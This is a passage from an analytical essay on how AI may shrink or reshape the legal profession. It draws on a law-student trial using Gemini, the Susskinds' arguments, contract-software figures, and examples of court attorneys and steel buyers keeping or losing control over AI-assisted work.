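Juniors who do find a place may learn differently, but not necessarily worse. In April 2026 Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published a trial with about 100 law students, described in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a memo summarising an unfamiliar area of law, and the others wrote it unaided. Everyone then answered questions and applied the law to new facts without AI. The researchers had predicted that the AI group would understand the law less well, but it did as well as the other group on the questions and better at applying the law.

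Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini, and many of the memos got slightly worse, including some by stronger writers. The researchers advise lawyers not to turn to AI when they are tired or short of time, though that is when they are most tempted to use it.

The trial lasted hours, whereas lawyers take years to learn their work. Its participants had also completed at least a year of law school without relying on AI for every exercise. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz remains cautious about first-year students using AI, because they need the core skills before they can judge its output. The fifth premise is therefore the weakest of the five. The trial suggests that juniors can still learn while using AI, although fewer are likely to be hired, based on the hiring figures.

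### The case that professions will decline

The best-known opponents of the adaptation argument are Richard Susskind, a British adviser on legal technology, and his son Daniel, an economist. In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), they argue that society gives lawyers and doctors exclusive rights over certain work, in return for competence and trustworthiness, because people need expertise they do not have. This arrangement made sense when expertise existed only in books and experts' heads. If software can give people the same help more cheaply, there is less reason to keep it.

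They describe two futures, one in which professionals use technology to do their traditional work more efficiently and another in which increasingly capable systems replace much of that work. They expect both to develop side by side for a time and the second to prevail in the long run.

The Susskinds also dispute the premise about judgement. They use "AI fallacy" to mean the belief that a machine can match an expert only by thinking like one. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without her intuition, and a contract program might produce a working contract without a lawyer's judgement. They argue that clients want a problem solved or avoided, and hire a lawyer only because that has been the way to get it done. The Susskinds accept that some tasks will remain for people, but doubt there will be enough to employ anything like today's number of professionals.

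In *A World Without Work* (2020), Daniel Susskind argues that cheaper legal services may well lead people to buy more of them, but that machines will do the extra work if they are better at it. In the example of the 500 contract reviews, lawyers' total hours stay the same only if each new review still takes a lawyer two hours.

Language models now draft contracts without having learned law the way lawyers do, which supports the Susskinds' point about the AI fallacy. Record employment is evidence against a quick decline, but they were writing about decades. Their argument is less convincing where people value having a human involved for its own sake. A company buying steel plate probably doesn't, but a defendant facing prison may want someone to stand beside her in court.

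Matt Lhoumeau, who runs the contract software company Concord, makes a narrower version of the opposing case, about routine contracts. In a sponsored article, *AI Will Make Lawyers Irrelevant For Most Contracts*, he reports that 65% of Concord's more than 1,500 customers have no legal team and that customers sign over 90% of the contracts on the platform without negotiation. He predicts that by 2035 companies with fewer than 500 employees will probably need no legal staff for routine contracts. He expects that computers will eventually negotiate with each other within limits that people set, as the steel manufacturer's agent already does.

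Lhoumeau profits if companies believe him, and people who buy contract software instead of hiring lawyers are not typical. But his figures fit the pattern of people making contracts without lawyers. They also suggest that AI may destroy fewer legal jobs than expected, because no lawyer was reviewing most of these contracts. The threat is greater for lawyers whom companies still pay to check standard agreements.

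Hoffman describes a more radical possibility, although he doubts it will happen. Two companies could write a short, informal agreement and name an AI model as its "compiler". Whenever a dispute arose, the model would generate the missing term. The manufacturer and the mill would save most of the cost of drafting, but they would lose the certainty that a detailed contract provides. Before it cuts 200 tonnes of plate, the mill wants to know whether a strike would excuse a late delivery. It could ask the model, but it would need a guarantee that the same model would give the same answer a year later.

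### A smaller or different profession

A middle view is that the profession will survive with fewer people or a different mix of people. Glinton (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI on the Legal Profession*, considers it better to ask how the structure of legal work is changing than whether AI will replace lawyers.

This view fits the current figures best because it explains how total employment can reach a record while British paralegal vacancies and graduate hiring at large American firms fall. *U.S. Legal Sector Adds Jobs, but Long-Term Growth Remains Uneven* describes an earlier stage of the same change, in which large firms added lawyers and revenue while technology reduced their need for support staff.

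A law firm can take on more work while employing fewer people. Suppose a firm has 20 partners and 80 junior lawyers. AI halves the time the juniors' work takes, and the firm wins 20% more business. It now needs 24 partners and 48 juniors, and it hires ten engineers. Its total staff falls from 100 to 82, and the number of juniors per partner falls from four to two.

The partners in this firm have adapted, and a survey of them would support every premise of the adaptation argument except possibly the last. The 32 juniors the firm no longer needs would answer differently. Statements about the future of "lawyers" often obscure this difference. The firm must also find its future partners among 48 juniors instead of 80, which may be enough if they stay and learn well.

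### Keeping a job and keeping control

People who say that professionals will adapt often claim both that professionals will keep their jobs and that they will keep meaningful control of the work. Either claim can be true without the other.

The court attorneys who check debt cases in Los Angeles have a workload that leaves them without much control over the outcome. Each year the court sends them as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the attorneys have four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements in files that average about 55 pages. In an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

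Nobody had automated this work, and the attorneys had the training and authority to object but lacked the time. The law students who audited the cases took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of the 2,000 they take at four minutes each, which would require roughly three more full-time attorneys. An AI assistant could change how much control the existing staff have without changing the number of jobs. It might give them more control by finding the relevant passages for them, or less if the court responds by cutting the four minutes to two and they start accepting whatever the assistant recommends.

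Well-paid lawyers can end up in a similar position. *City law firms 'sleepwalking into a crisis' over AI overreliance* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports a warning that London's large commercial firms treat AI as a definitive authority. A partner who signs whatever the model drafts keeps her job, but the model makes the decisions. A law requiring a lawyer's signature on every contract would protect such jobs without improving the contracts.

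The steel manufacturer could have the opposite experience. Suppose it employed eight buyers before it adopted the purchasing agent and now employs two. The agent places 4,000 orders a month within enforced limits and refers 200 unusual ones to the buyers. At half an hour each, these take 100 of the roughly 320 hours the two buyers work in a month. They spend the rest negotiating framework contracts, revising the agent's limits and testing it with planted errors. Both have bought steel for 15 years and can stop any order. The company may well have better control of its purchasing than when eight hurried buyers placed the orders by hand, although six of them have lost their jobs.

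This control lasts only as long as the two buyers stay, because the agent now handles the ordinary orders they learned on. To replace them, the company has to hire a trainee years before it needs her and let her negotiate orders that the agent could have placed more cheaply.
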